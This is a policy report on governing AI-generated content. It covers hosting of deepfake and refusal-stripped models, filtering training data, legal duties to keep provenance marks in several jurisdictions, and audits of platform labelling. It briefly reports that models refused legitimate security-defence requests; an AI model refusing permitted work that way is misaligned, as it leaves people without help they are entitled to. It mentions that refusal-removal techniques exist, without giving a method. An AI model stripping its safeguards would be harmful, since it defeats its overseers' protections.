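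Journalists working on Transformer's article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent Hugging Face links to deepfake models, and the company removed some but not all of them. The article described those models as clear breaches of the site's own policies. The files had moved to Hugging Face because another host banned them, and Hugging Face's rules had little effect until somebody complained.

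GitHub mainly stores code, so a rule about finished models would affect it less than a rule about software for altering them. GitHub and Hugging Face jointly objected to California's revocation rule and preferred that the law deal directly with those who modify models, an approach that supporters of placing the duty on developers and hosts consider unworkable.

Hosts would struggle to find altered models reliably on their own. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, but Casper and colleagues estimate that charting a site as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with more models arriving every day. Current methods also can't handle models made by merging several others. Requiring hosts to screen every upload is therefore unrealistic for now, but they could realistically be required to act on openly labelled models and specific complaints.

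### Useful knowledge lost to the filter

A vaccine researcher may need the same paper as a would-be poisoner. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set the filters in *Deep Ignorance* to remove too much rather than too little, and they accept that this could affect models in ways that standard exams miss. A small laboratory that relies on a free model would lose the most, since it may have no alternative.

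A vaccine researcher can still get some help from a model trained on filtered data by pasting the relevant papers into the prompt. Someone planning a poisoning could do the same, but the authors think a model adds little for a person who could find and read those papers without it. That may be too optimistic, because understanding a paper is often harder than finding it. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has properly tested how well a large model can research a subject that was missing from its training data.

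O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer running a model on its own servers could connect only trusted users to a database of sensitive material. The public could then download filtered weights, while approved laboratories used the hosted model with the database. Small university groups might again struggle to get approval, but they would lose access to only one narrow subject.

This reply is much weaker for computer security, where attack and defence draw on largely the same knowledge. Models often refused legitimate requests from the students defending live systems, but those students would be worse off with a model that had never learned how attacks work. Casper and colleagues treat this overlap as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a duty to filter training data should apply only in fields such as weapons biology, where the dangerous knowledge is limited enough to separate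 from the rest.

Within those fields, people who value software freedom might appreciate that filtering puts no condition on the user. Anyone may still remove the refusals, retrain the model and share the result. The developer also has less reason to make the model refuse harmless biology questions. Free software advocates would probably object, however, that O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out.

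### Hosts as private censors

If the law makes a few sites responsible for what people upload, those sites decide what everyone else can download. Their staff may judge disputed models poorly, and a company that can be penalized only for leaving a file up will tend to take it down.

Chinese developers train some models to avoid subjects that their government considers sensitive, and the techniques that remove other refusals can remove those too. In *Please tell me that HF doesn't actually humour reports from PRC nationalists*, a February 2025 post on Hugging Face's forum, Nafnlaus complained that somebody had reported a dataset designed to undo this censorship. A rule against "models with safeguards removed" would give such reports legal force, because refusing to discuss a massacre and refusing to explain nerve gas are both behaviors that developers train into models.

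Supporters of a duty on hosts can reply that private censorship already exists. Payment companies, which are unelected and offer users no appeal, pushed Civitai into its ban. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's policy lets it restrict files case by case, even if they break none of its listed rules, and sets out no criteria for doing so. A statute could leave hosts with less discretion than they have now by listing the prohibited purposes, requiring a specific complaint before a host must act, and giving the uploader reasons and an appeal to somebody outside the company.

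That reply works only if the list describes harms and doesn't mention refusals. The EU's ban on nudification systems is a usable template because it covers systems based on what they produce, whether or not anybody removed a safeguard. Under a similar rule, hosts could keep the dataset that undoes political censorship but would have to remove the tool for making nude images of classmates. An uncensored general-purpose chatbot is harder to place, since it can help someone write a crime novel or commit a crime. For such chatbots, a host could keep the log-in and warning that *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated* already has, and remove only models whose makers built or advertised them for a prohibited use.

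## Who must keep provenance marks under EU, Chinese, Indian and US federal law

Whether a platform breaks the law when it resizes a picture and so removes its provenance credential depends on the jurisdiction. From January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance marks. The European Union only encourages platforms to keep them. China requires platforms to check for marks and add new ones, and India makes a platform's legal immunity depend partly on how it handles AI content. US federal law has no rule written for AI marks, so people who object to their removal have to rely on copyright law.

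The EU has two rows in the table because companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which goes further than the AI Act on the removal of provenance marks.

| Rule | Who it binds | Forbidden act | State of mind | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers, not platforms | Releasing unmarked AI output, or showing deepfakes without saying so. No ban on removal | None required, though intent can affect the fine | Standard editing, minor changes, authorised police work | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
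| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign | Removing metadata from inputs, offering tools to defeat marks | Intent, for removal | Good-faith processing, security audits, research | No fine of its own |
| China's labelling measures | Everyone, with extra duties for platforms | Deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, or supplying tools for it | Malice, for removal. None for platforms' labelling duties | A user can ask for a copy without the visible label | Set by other laws |
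| India's IT Rules | Online intermediaries, with extra duties for large social media | Enabling anyone to change, suppress or remove labels or metadata | None stated for removal | Routine editing, good-faith documents, accessibility | Loss of immunity for users' content |
| US copyright law | Everyone | Removing copyright information | Intent, plus reason to know that it will help infringement | Permission from the owner or the law | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation in civil cases |

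### Providers, deployers and platforms in the EU

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make the marks detectable. A deployer must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither duty mentions people who only pass content on.

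The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these obligations apply to intermediaries. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them until a court disagrees.

A company that modifies an existing generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The guidelines set no minimum amount of retraining for this, although a one-third computing threshold applies to modified *models*. A company that fine-tunes far below that threshold may therefore still have to mark every picture its app produces. The original provider remains responsible for the original system.

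The same reasoning probably covers most API wrappers, which California's Act leaves hard to classify. Suppose a company sells a photo app under its own name and sends users' requests to another firm's model. The company may rely on the marks the other firm adds, but it must show that they meet the legal standard. If the app deletes the metadata before the customer sees the picture, the company is responsible.

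According to paragraph 16 of the guidelines, a company that only distributes other people's AI content, such as a platform, is not a deployer and has no liability under the AI Act. Such companies are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and to help people detect AI content. The Act also exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes, and the European Commission applies this exemption to deepfakes that individuals post on social media. So if a private person posts the picture of the flooded high street as a real event, the company that made the image generator had to mark the picture, but nobody who handles it afterwards has to keep the mark.

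An advertising agency that made the same picture for a client would be a deployer. Under the guidelines, the agency should take proportionate steps to ensure that viewers see its label when they first encounter the picture. For example, it could require this in its contracts with the companies that distribute the picture, which amounts to a flow-down clause for visible labels.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including disinformation. The Commission thinks provenance marks can help them do so. The law firm Slaughter and May asks who would be liable if somebody stripped the mark from a deepfake and it spread widely. The Code leaves open whether it would be the platform that carried the picture or the provider whose mark failed. The Digital Services Act gives regulators some leverage, but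 it requires platforms to reduce risks rather than preserve marks. A platform that recognised AI pictures by another method could argue that it had done enough, even if it discarded every credential.

### Open-source releases and personal data

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 50. Anyone who gives away a complete image generator must make it mark its pictures, just like a company that charges for one.

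Article 50 doesn't cover *components*, meaning models, datasets or software tools that aren't AI systems in themselves. The European Commission only encourages their publishers to build in marking where feasible. A file of weights on Hugging Face will often be a component. A company that turns the weights into an app becomes the provider and has to add the marks. If a hobbyist runs them at home and posts the results for fun, there may be no provider with a duty to mark anything. This is a large gap, but a rule to close it would be very hard to enforce against individuals.

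The guidelines protect privacy more than California's Act, which requires a unique identifier in each mark. They state that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Providers also don't have to record the content's full history. A compliant mark therefore poses less risk to a satirist in the EU, but may give viewers less information about how a picture was changed.

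### What Measure 1.2 of the Code requires

Most of the EU's rules on removing provenance marks are in Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morais Leitão. The Commission says companies that sign the Code can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others have to prove their own methods are adequate.

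Measure 1.2 asks signatories to make their "best efforts" to preserve metadata. It works as follows:

1. When a user gives the system a marked file to transform, the system keeps the existing metadata, as long as this is technically feasible and the metadata follows an open standard. The signatory may still replace metadata in good faith to keep it accurate, or for purposes such as security audits and research.
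2. The signatory's usage policy, contract terms or documentation must forbid customers and third parties to remove or tamper with metadata intentionally. The same legitimate purposes are exempt.
3. For a free and open-source release, the signatory only has to describe this as good practice in the documentation. It doesn't have to add a prohibition to the licence.
4. The signatory may not offer, promote or advertise tools whose purpose is to defeat machine-readable marks.

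The third rule avoids a conflict with the free software movement, which would reject a licence that forbade users to remove anything. It also means the Code protects the marking step least in software that anyone can edit.

The first rule covers only metadata, so a signatory whose image enhancer accidentally destroys another company's watermark doesn't breach the duty to preserve inputs. The enhancer isn't a forbidden tool either, because it has a different purpose. The Code instead requires the company that added the watermark to make it robust to common changes such as cropping and compression. This is reasonable for now, because one company often can't detect another's watermark and so can't know that it has destroyed it.

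California's lawmakers removed a ban on tools designed mainly to strip marks, so the fourth rule fills a gap in their Act. But the rule binds only signatories, and a business that sells watermark removal has no reason to sign.

The Code acknowledges that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed", and signatories aren't responsible for customers who break their terms. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the second draft, noted that the drafters hadn't suggested any way for businesses to stop people removing marks before sending content on. It also questioned the logic of requiring this, because someone might use part of a generated picture in another work where a label makes little sense. This is a good objection to permanent *visible* labels, since a film-maker who uses an AI-generated cloud in one shot shouldn't have to display a warning over it. The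 objection is weaker against hidden metadata, which doesn't affect how the film looks.

Authorities may still use Measure 1.2 to judge companies that don't sign the Code. In its guidelines, the Commission expects these companies to compare their own measures with the Code and explain how theirs satisfy the law. A non-signatory could argue that Article 50 requires it to mark its own output, not to preserve metadata in someone else's. The Act's wording seems to support that argument, but no court has ruled on it.

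### The duties that model developers escaped

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) would have put much more of the work on the companies that train models than the Code does. It proposed that signatories build marking into their models before release and supply a way to detect the marks. For an open-weight model, they would have had to encode a watermark in the weights during training. Fine-tuners and app makers would then have received the watermark with the model, without needing to switch it on.

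A serious weakness, acknowledged in the draft's glossary, is that a model that watermarks its own output has to contain the secret key in some form, so anyone who downloads the model can try to extract it. Further training might also weaken the watermark, as it can weaken refusals. Even so, a watermark in the weights could have marked the output of the many people who use open models and don't want to hide that they do.

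The second draft, in March 2026, only "encouraged" model developers to do this. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) described it as simpler, more flexible and less burdensome. Cooley pointed out that the burden would shift to companies that build systems on other people's models, because they could no longer assume that the models came with watermarking. The final Code still encourages model developers to do this and lets them sign voluntarily.

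Slaughter and May considered the final wording consistent with Article 50, which applies to systems and not to models. A voluntary code is a weak basis for duties that the legislature left out. The result is awkward, though, for a start-up that builds an image app, because it now has to check whether its supplier's marks are good enough and add its own if they aren't. Cooley noted that commercial contracts might require model developers to add watermarks even if the Code doesn't. The Commission also suggests that developers of models with systemic risk could use marking to help meet their separate duty to reduce that risk.

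The final version also softens the rule on removal. The first draft required signatories to keep existing detectable marks, including watermarks, in place, with no exception for good faith or technical difficulty. A signatory whose software accidentally damaged a mark might have breached that draft but would probably comply with the final version.

### Who signed, and enforcement so far

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs among them. Its list does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs or TikTok.

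A company can comply with the Act without signing. Adobe sits on C2PA's steering committee, so its absence from the signatories probably doesn't mean it opposes provenance marks. The absence of Midjourney and Stability AI may matter more, because image generators are their main business and they have not promised to preserve the metadata on pictures that users upload for editing.

Meta, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, but it only encourages them to preserve metadata on the platforms they operate, such as Instagram, YouTube and LinkedIn. Meta can therefore have a firm commitment to mark its images without being obliged to keep the marks on images posted to Instagram.

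Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Nobody has to go back and mark content made before August.

National authorities enforce most of these rules. The Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own model, and anyone may file a complaint. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December deadline, noted that Poland's new AI office had started work on 28 October with powers to inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and fine them. According to the same report, detailed EU standards for marking and for making detectors work together were still in preparation. No authority appears to have announced a fine for missing marks, but the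 deadline for older systems passed only days ago.

### China's duty to read labels and write new ones

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content came into force on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that might confuse or mislead the public, and hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated files. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures jointly with three other government bodies.

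Platforms must check the metadata of files that users upload. If they find a hidden label, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares that AI made the content, they must label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but they detect a visible label or other traces of AI, they must label the content as suspected AI. In all three cases, they must also write new metadata recording the content's status, the platform's name or code, and a reference number. The accompanying technical standard has separate fields for the company that generated the content and the one that spread it.

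A duty to produce a labelled file deals with resizing better than a ban on stripping provenance marks does. A platform may make any number of smaller copies if the ones it publishes carry a new provenance record. Its engineers' intentions don't matter, because compliance depends on whether the published file is labelled.

A later platform can also repair an earlier one's mistake, which changes the arithmetic of the chain. Suppose each platform keeps an existing mark with probability *p* and restores a missing one with probability *r*. If *mₖ* is the chance that the picture has a mark after platform *k*, then

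mₖ = p × mₖ₋₁ + r × (1 − mₖ₋₁).

If each platform keeps 90% of the marks it receives (*p* = 90%) and none restores missing ones, about 59% of marks survive five platforms. If each platform also restores marks to half of the pictures that arrive without one, about 84% of pictures have a mark after five platforms. These figures are only illustrative. The drawback of restoration is that a detector that finds AI pictures will also flag some genuine photographs as suspected AI.

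China's measures forbid any organisation or individual to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to supply tools or services for others to do so. China's earlier rules on deepfakes, in force since January 2023, banned removal by technical means without mentioning malice. The newer wording could allow people to remove a label for a harmless reason, but the measures don't define "maliciously", so officials have a lot of discretion over which reasons count.

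A company may give users content without the visible label if they ask for it and its terms make clear that they are then responsible for labelling. The company must record who received the content and keep those records for at least six months. These records, together with the reference numbers that platforms add, make it easier to trace a picture back to a person. This could endanger critics of the government, a risk C2PA warned of in its own assessment of how states could misuse signed credentials.

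China's labelling measures contain no fines of their own and refer regulators to other laws. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced that it had taken action against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Those figures suggest active enforcement against people who post, but they are little evidence of whether platforms preserve the hidden labels, since viewers can't see when one is missing and so are unlikely to report it.

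### India's condition on platform immunity

India amended its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that look or sound real, but not text. Routine editing is exempt if it doesn't materially change the meaning, and so are good-faith documents, teaching materials and improvements to accessibility.

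India's rules apply to *intermediaries*, companies that store or transmit information for other people. An intermediary whose service can be used to create or spread realistic AI content must label that content prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata in it, including a unique identifier. The intermediary may not enable anyone to modify, suppress or remove the label or metadata.

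That last clause does not mention knowledge or intent, so it looks stricter than the rules in California or China. An app with a button for deleting the label clearly "enables" removal, but it is less clear whether a platform does so when its own software drops the metadata from every resized picture. A court would probably find a breach if it focused on the word "permanent", but might not if it read the clause as being about features for users.

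Before publishing a post, social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it contains realistic AI content, check the answer with technical tools, and label the content if it turns out to be AI-made. A company that knowingly allows content that breaks these rules, or knowingly fails to act on it, is treated as having failed in its duty of care.

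An intermediary that breaks the rules can lose its "safe harbour", the immunity that normally protects it from liability for what its users post. How much this matters depends on the harm the content does. A platform that strips the mark from a fake video that ruins somebody's business could face the same claim as the person who made the video, whereas losing immunity for a harmless picture of a cat has no practical effect because nobody has a reason to sue. Concentrating the penalty on serious harm is sensible, but it gives platforms little reason to repair the software that handles ordinary pictures.

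Enforcement in India is also hard to count, because the law sets no schedule of fines for lost metadata and the question would normally come up only in a case about something else, such as defamation or fraud. No Indian court appears to have withdrawn a platform's immunity for removing a provenance mark.

### Why US copyright law fits AI marks poorly

The closest rule in US federal law dates from 1998 and protects *copyright management information*, which includes a work's title, author, owner and terms of use. Section 1202 of the copyright statute forbids intentionally removing this information without permission if the person removing it knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will help somebody infringe copyright. Victims can claim $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and deliberate removal for profit can be a crime.

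The list of protected information in the US statute, 17 U.S.C. § 1202, does not include a statement that AI made a picture. It also does not include the name of the image generator, since a generator is neither an author nor an owner. The Copyright Office can add items by regulation, but that would not change the rule that only works with a human author get copyright. The Office's position is that writing a prompt is not normally enough to make someone the author of the result. If nobody owns the copyright in an image, removing its credential can't help anyone infringe it.

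A photographer's signed credential is much better protected, because it can name the author and owner of a copyrighted work. But the photographer still has to prove that whoever removed it knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would lead to infringement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), two photographers sued a company whose software for property listings dropped the metadata from their pictures. A federal appeals court ruled for the company because the photographers hadn't shown that it had this knowledge. The company's situation closely resembles that of a social media platform that resizes an upload, so the case is a serious obstacle to using Section 1202 against platforms.

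The COPIED Act, a bill that Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich reintroduced in April 2025, would require companies that sell generative tools to let users attach provenance information. It would bar anyone from knowingly removing that information as part of an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Large platforms, defined as those with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users, would face a separate ban on removing or disabling it. The platform ban would not require proof of knowledge or deception, but it has an exception for security research.

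The bill would therefore be stricter on platforms than California's Act, which forbids a platform to remove a mark only if it does so knowingly and preserving the mark is feasible. A platform could breach the bill by losing metadata during ordinary resizing, even without noticing. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and the owners of the content could sue. The bill would also bar companies from training AI on marked content without the owner's consent, which gives artists and publishers a reason to support it and AI developers a strong reason to oppose it.

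The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and has not become law. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, two days after California's rules for platforms begin.

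## Whether provenance marks survive on social media platforms

California's rules for platforms haven't taken effect and EU law doesn't require platforms to keep provenance marks, so audits in Europe and America mostly measure what platforms do voluntarily. Two of those audits, six months apart, found that Instagram labelled 14% and then 82% of AI uploads. Some of that gap reflects improvement, and some comes from differences in what the audits tested.

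### Reading, labelling and keeping a mark

A platform *reads* a mark if its software finds the mark in an uploaded file. It *labels* the post if it tells viewers that AI was involved. It *keeps* the mark if the copy it serves still carries the mark or a new one with the same information.

A platform can read provenance data, preserve it or label the picture without doing all three. LinkedIn, for example, labels pictures but strips their metadata. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Platforms also label posts that arrived without a mark, because the person posting ticked a box or a classifier flagged the picture as AI-made.

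Once someone downloads a file and posts it elsewhere, only a provenance mark kept in the file is still useful. An audit that counts only the labels a platform displays can therefore give a good score to a platform that removes the marks from every file.

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues' *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the written policies of 40 platforms. Nine platforms said they look for signals such as content credentials in uploaded files. These nine included Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, the five platforms Indicator tested. When any of these five misses a marked file, it fails to do something its own help pages describe.

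### Test uploads from October 2025 to September 2026

Over three weeks in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share of images, 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

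The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test from the same period that also looked at the files. The newspaper made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a credential naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube showed viewers a disclosure, which they had to open the description to see and which didn't mention AI. One video is too few to rank the platforms, but the identical results are good evidence that platforms normally stripped credentials in late 2025.

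Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 67% each. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested more generators on fewer platforms in September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's marking rules began to apply. They proceeded as follows:

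1. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so this produced 17 files.
2. They checked each file with four public verification methods. Fifteen carried a machine-readable sign of AI.
3. They posted the files from an empty account to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. YouTube took only the videos, which made 59 uploads in all.
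4. After 24 hours they recorded which posts had an automatic label. They then downloaded the copies they could and ran the same four checks again.

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table compares these results with Indicator's from March.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 | Metadata in downloaded copies, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
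| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) | C2PA data in some copies |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | TikTok's own C2PA data on posts it had labelled |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | Mostly gone |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | Mostly gone |

The two tests used different generators, and 17 files from one account on one day is a small sample, so the columns don't measure a trend precisely. But Instagram's change is too large to be a sampling accident. In September it labelled all 11 files that carried a verifiable Content Credential. Two of these, from Adobe, had no watermark, so Meta has probably begun to read C2PA data.

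Platforms don't always rely on provenance marks to label AI content. Instagram labelled an image from the generator Luma, and YouTube labelled a video, although the only sign of AI on either was a visible logo. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove a label that came from this system, but not one based on more reliable signals. This distinction is sensible because a classifier can mistake a genuine video for AI. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* likewise recommends letting viewers distinguish high-confidence signals from weaker ones.

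Without the Luma files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. About a third of the uploads with a machine-readable mark therefore went unlabelled, even though they were posted straight from the generator with no attempt to hide the mark.

### Labels on posts that people see

Ordinary posts are harder to assess because the file may have been edited, screenshotted or posted on another platform first. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 recent posts from the same four platforms by searching for 15 topical words, such as "war", "storm" and "migrants", and five words about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand.

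Among the 400 posts found through topical words, the researchers identified 43 deepfakes, meaning artificial content realistic enough to pass for genuine. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. The true number of deepfakes was probably higher, because the researchers counted a post as artificial only if they saw clear signs of it. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear turned out to have AI labels. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

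If almost no genuine posts have a label, these figures mean that a viewer who first thought a post was equally likely to be genuine or a deepfake should, on seeing no label, still put the chance of a deepfake at 40%. But viewers may not reason that way. Rijsbosch and colleagues review several experiments that found that labelling some AI content can make people more inclined to believe misleading AI content without a label.

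People who post AI content still do much of the labelling themselves. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had added about 40% of the labels in the full collection, a smaller share than in earlier audits. In August 2025, the research group AI Forensics studied TikTok accounts that automatically produce AI videos. It found that creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%, so nearly all the labels came from creators.

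Labels may also be hard to find. TikTok and X showed all their labels directly on the post, but 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the description, one or two taps away.

### What TikTok writes into the file

TikTok promised in 2024 that Content Credentials would remain on content after people downloaded it, as MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata* reported. In October 2025, a Washington Post test found the credential gone. By September 2026, TikTok was consistently writing its own C2PA credential into posts it had labelled as AI. Chinese law requires a similar approach.

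A new credential loses some history, such as which tool made the picture, but it gives the next platform the main fact. It can also leave out details that would expose a source. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a WITNESS scenario in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously, but her C2PA-enabled editing software asked for her name and email address when she installed it.

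TikTok's method works only if it detects the original mark. In September it missed both files from OpenAI, although both carried valid credentials. Someone who downloads a ChatGPT picture from TikTok may therefore get a copy with neither OpenAI's credential nor TikTok's.

Two months before that test, C2PA (2026) had promoted TikTok to its steering committee, where OpenAI also sits, and praised TikTok's "early and scaled implementation". According to the announcement, TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content through credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations. The announcement gave no separate figure for credentials, so the total is weak evidence of how often TikTok reads them.

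TikTok rewrites credentials on a very large service, so losing them during compression is avoidable. Brendan Quinn, the managing director of IPTC, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they had the will. That timeline is optimistic for a service that handles billions of files, but he is right that the obstacle isn't an unsolved technical problem.

### Why platforms miss marked files

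The most common cause of failure in the March audit was that AI companies wrote marks in formats that some platforms did not read. Meta AI marked its images with a metadata property defined by IPTC, while OpenAI and Google put the same information inside a C2PA credential. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, and IPTC inferred that LinkedIn read C2PA data but not the plain property. This would account for LinkedIn's 67% recognition rate if each company supplied about a third of the files.

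Pinterest got the same score for a different reason. It read both formats, but its software could handle only OpenAI's simpler credentials, because Google used a different version of the C2PA specification. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both formats, which would take very little effort and require no agreement among platforms.

Meta still hadn't done so in September, and its test image carried only the IPTC property. TikTok had missed such images in March but now labelled this one. X did not label it.

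Files from Kling AI, a Chinese generator, carried a metadata field named "AIGC", which appears to follow China's labelling standard. Only one of seven Kling uploads got a label. The format alone can't explain the missing labels, because a video from another tool, HappyHorse, carried the same kind of field and got a label on three of four platforms.

Indicator found that the device used to upload a file also made a difference. Phones and apps often convert or compress a file before sending it, so the mark may disappear before the platform's software can check for it. If that is what happened, better detection software on the platform's servers wouldn't help.

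Some files start without a mark. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the developer version of Sora added no visible logo or credential, so videos from apps built on its API had no mark for a platform to read. OpenAI seems to have changed this, since the video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through its developer site in September 2026 carried a credential.

Platforms also had reasons unrelated to AI for discarding metadata. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* lists saving bandwidth and protecting users' privacy. It advises scientists to send original image files directly to journals. A platform that wants to keep AI marks has to exempt them from a process that otherwise serves its users quite well.

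### How few published pictures carry a credential

Few images have credentials for a platform to preserve. IPTC's crawler, Metawatch, fetches images from websites, apparently mostly those of news publishers, and checks their metadata. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the crawler found C2PA data in only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by mid-June 2026, up from four images (0.09%) in May.

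Of the 15 signed files, OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. IPTC's own site hosted four, and the other 11 came from other organisations. Thirteen passed validation. One had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its signature because it had been changed after signing. IPTC says this typically happens when a delivery network compresses images.

None of the signers was a camera maker, although cameras were supposed to supply credentials for genuine photographs. *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (PetaPixel, 2025) reports that Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. PetaPixel's staff spent two weeks with a browser extension that displays credentials on web pages and found it mostly useless because they saw so few credentials. More devices have added support since then. Content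 Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* describes Sony's first camcorder to sign video, released in July 2025, and the consultancy Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance* lists Samsung's Galaxy S25 and Google's Pixel 10 as phones that sign pictures when they take them.

The crawl doesn't show whether photographs without a credential never had one or lost it before publication. Either way, readers of those sites almost never get a credential with a photograph.

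AI generators' output carries credentials much more often than news photographs do. In the September test, 11 of the 17 files had a verifiable credential, while only 0.22% of news photographs have one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) considers it necessary to treat missing credentials as suspicious, to deter people from removing them. The imbalance weakens any such plan, because a viewer who followed the rule would have to distrust almost all news photographs.

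Membership figures are more favourable. Microsoft counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates supporting Content Credentials. But joining is a poor guide to what a company's products do, since Meta was already on C2PA's steering committee when Instagram labelled 14% of Indicator's images.

### Whether a surviving credential can be trusted

If platforms preserved credentials better, they would also preserve false ones. A C2PA signature can carry a trusted timestamp from an outside service. Golaszewski and colleagues' security analysis of the standard found that an attacker can alter this timestamp, because the software that writes a credential and the software that checks it don't reliably agree on what the timestamp is. This is serious for news pictures, because a common deception is to present an old photograph as current.

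They also criticised C2PA's product certification programme, which in its earliest version approved products without a technical review or defined requirements. Supporters of the standard reply that it has since become stricter. Kaptur (2026), reporting from an industry conference, explains that companies could once join the interim list of trusted signers by doing little more than emailing in a certificate. Now only products that have passed the certification programme can create signatures that count as trusted, and the programme sets strict rules for handling signing keys. This answers the complaint about missing requirements, but showing that certified products meet them would take another independent test.

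In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced images with a valid credential asserting that a human had made them and a watermark in the pixels identifying them as AI-generated. The credential check and the watermark check each pass when software runs them separately, because neither takes account of the other. A platform that reads only credentials would therefore present such an image as human work. The remedy is to run both checks and treat a contradiction as a warning, which requires access to the right watermark detector.

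In June 2026 the American research institute RAND published a broader criticism, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. According to a marketing company's guide, Make Influence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, RAND argued that the standard works only if every step from camera to screen supports it, which is unrealistic when most platforms recompress everything they receive. The audits support RAND's description of current practice, but its conclusion seems too pessimistic about large platforms, since TikTok recompresses videos and still writes credentials into them. The conclusion is more convincing for the many smaller sites that have no engineers to spare and are not legally required to support the standard.

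There is still reason to keep AI marks despite these weaknesses. Few people have a motive to forge a "made with AI" credential, apart from those who want to discredit a genuine picture. People have much stronger motives to forge a credential showing that a camera took the picture, so the security problems mainly threaten credentials for photographs.

### Watermarks as a fallback

Watermarks survived better than metadata in the September test. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked the downloaded copies, most of the original signals were gone, but those used by Google's and OpenAI's verification tools were still detectable.

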